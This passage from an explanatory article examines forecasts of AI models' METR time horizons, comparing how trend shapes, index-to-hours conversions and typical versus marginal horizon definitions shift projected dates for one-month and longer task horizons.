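| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours |

The revision alone would delay a projected date by about a month. METR's suite can measure 80% horizons for Mythos Preview, but it can't be used to check the 50% figures. Barry predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, later 4.6, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. He points out that METR tested an early version, while Anthropic's index describes the version launched on 7 April, which the UK's AI Security Institute found to be stronger on some cybersecurity tests. Until METR tests the launch version, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from error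 in the prediction. A forecaster who paired METR's measurement with the launch date would be using the date of a different version from the one METR tested.

Predicted horizons are also weaker evidence about the trend than they look, because they all rely on the same conversion from index points to hours. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4 months. If a doubling actually took six points, the horizon would double every 4.8 months, and the wait for a one-month horizon would be 3 months longer. Predicting horizons for more models with the same conversion would not correct this error.

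### Four trend shapes that fit equally well

The date formula assumes a constant doubling time. Moss dropped that assumption in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* and fitted four trend shapes to METR's current data, which then ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. One was the usual straight line on the log scale. A quadratic and a power law allowed growth to speed up, and a fourth curve levelled off. All four fitted about equally well by Moss's measures of predictive accuracy, but they gave different dates for the 50% horizon:

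| Trend | Reaches one month (95% interval) | Reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

The levelling-off curve almost never reaches either threshold. Among the other curves, the choice of shape moves the one-month date by up to 10 months and the 125-year date by up to 31 months. Moss's doubling time for the straight line, 4.3 months, is close to METR's. The dates are later than May 2027 because they come from a different model and from data that stop before Opus 4.6.

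Moss claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The claim depends on a distinction between a "typical" horizon, which applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, and a "marginal" horizon, which applies to a task drawn at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes.

A gap that size is a level error, so it should delay milestones by a fixed amount. The ratio of 21.1 to 0.8 is 4.7 doublings, or 20 months at 4.3 months each. With the straight line, switching from typical to marginal horizons delays both milestones by 20 months. Moss's limit of about a year applies to the curves that speed up, where the delay is 10 to 14 months because later doublings come faster.

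Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, and Moss agreed that calling METR's figure "typical" had been wrong. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, Kwa read Moss's analysis as giving a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry thought that Moss had made the marginal horizon too short by treating errors in the estimated task lengths as real variation in difficulty. Barry's Bayesian model gives 80% horizons about twice METR's, which would bring the 80% milestones forward by about 4 months, while Moss's correction would delay them by about a year or more.

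On the shape of the trend, Kwa objected that METR has data back to 2019. He expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves to all the models and found the fits just as hard to tell apart, although the early models made a bend visible in the data. Korenblit, who also allowed for error in the human times, placed the bend in early 2024. A bent line did slightly better than a straight one, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". Epoch AI likewise found that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it could not determine a growth rate.

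This choice affects the projected date far more than any level error does. METR's January note cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project with a setting for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. Changing that setting alone moves the projected arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and Kwa says there is little data to set it with. A level error would have to overstate today's horizons by 66 doublings to cause the same 22-year delay at 4 months per doubling.
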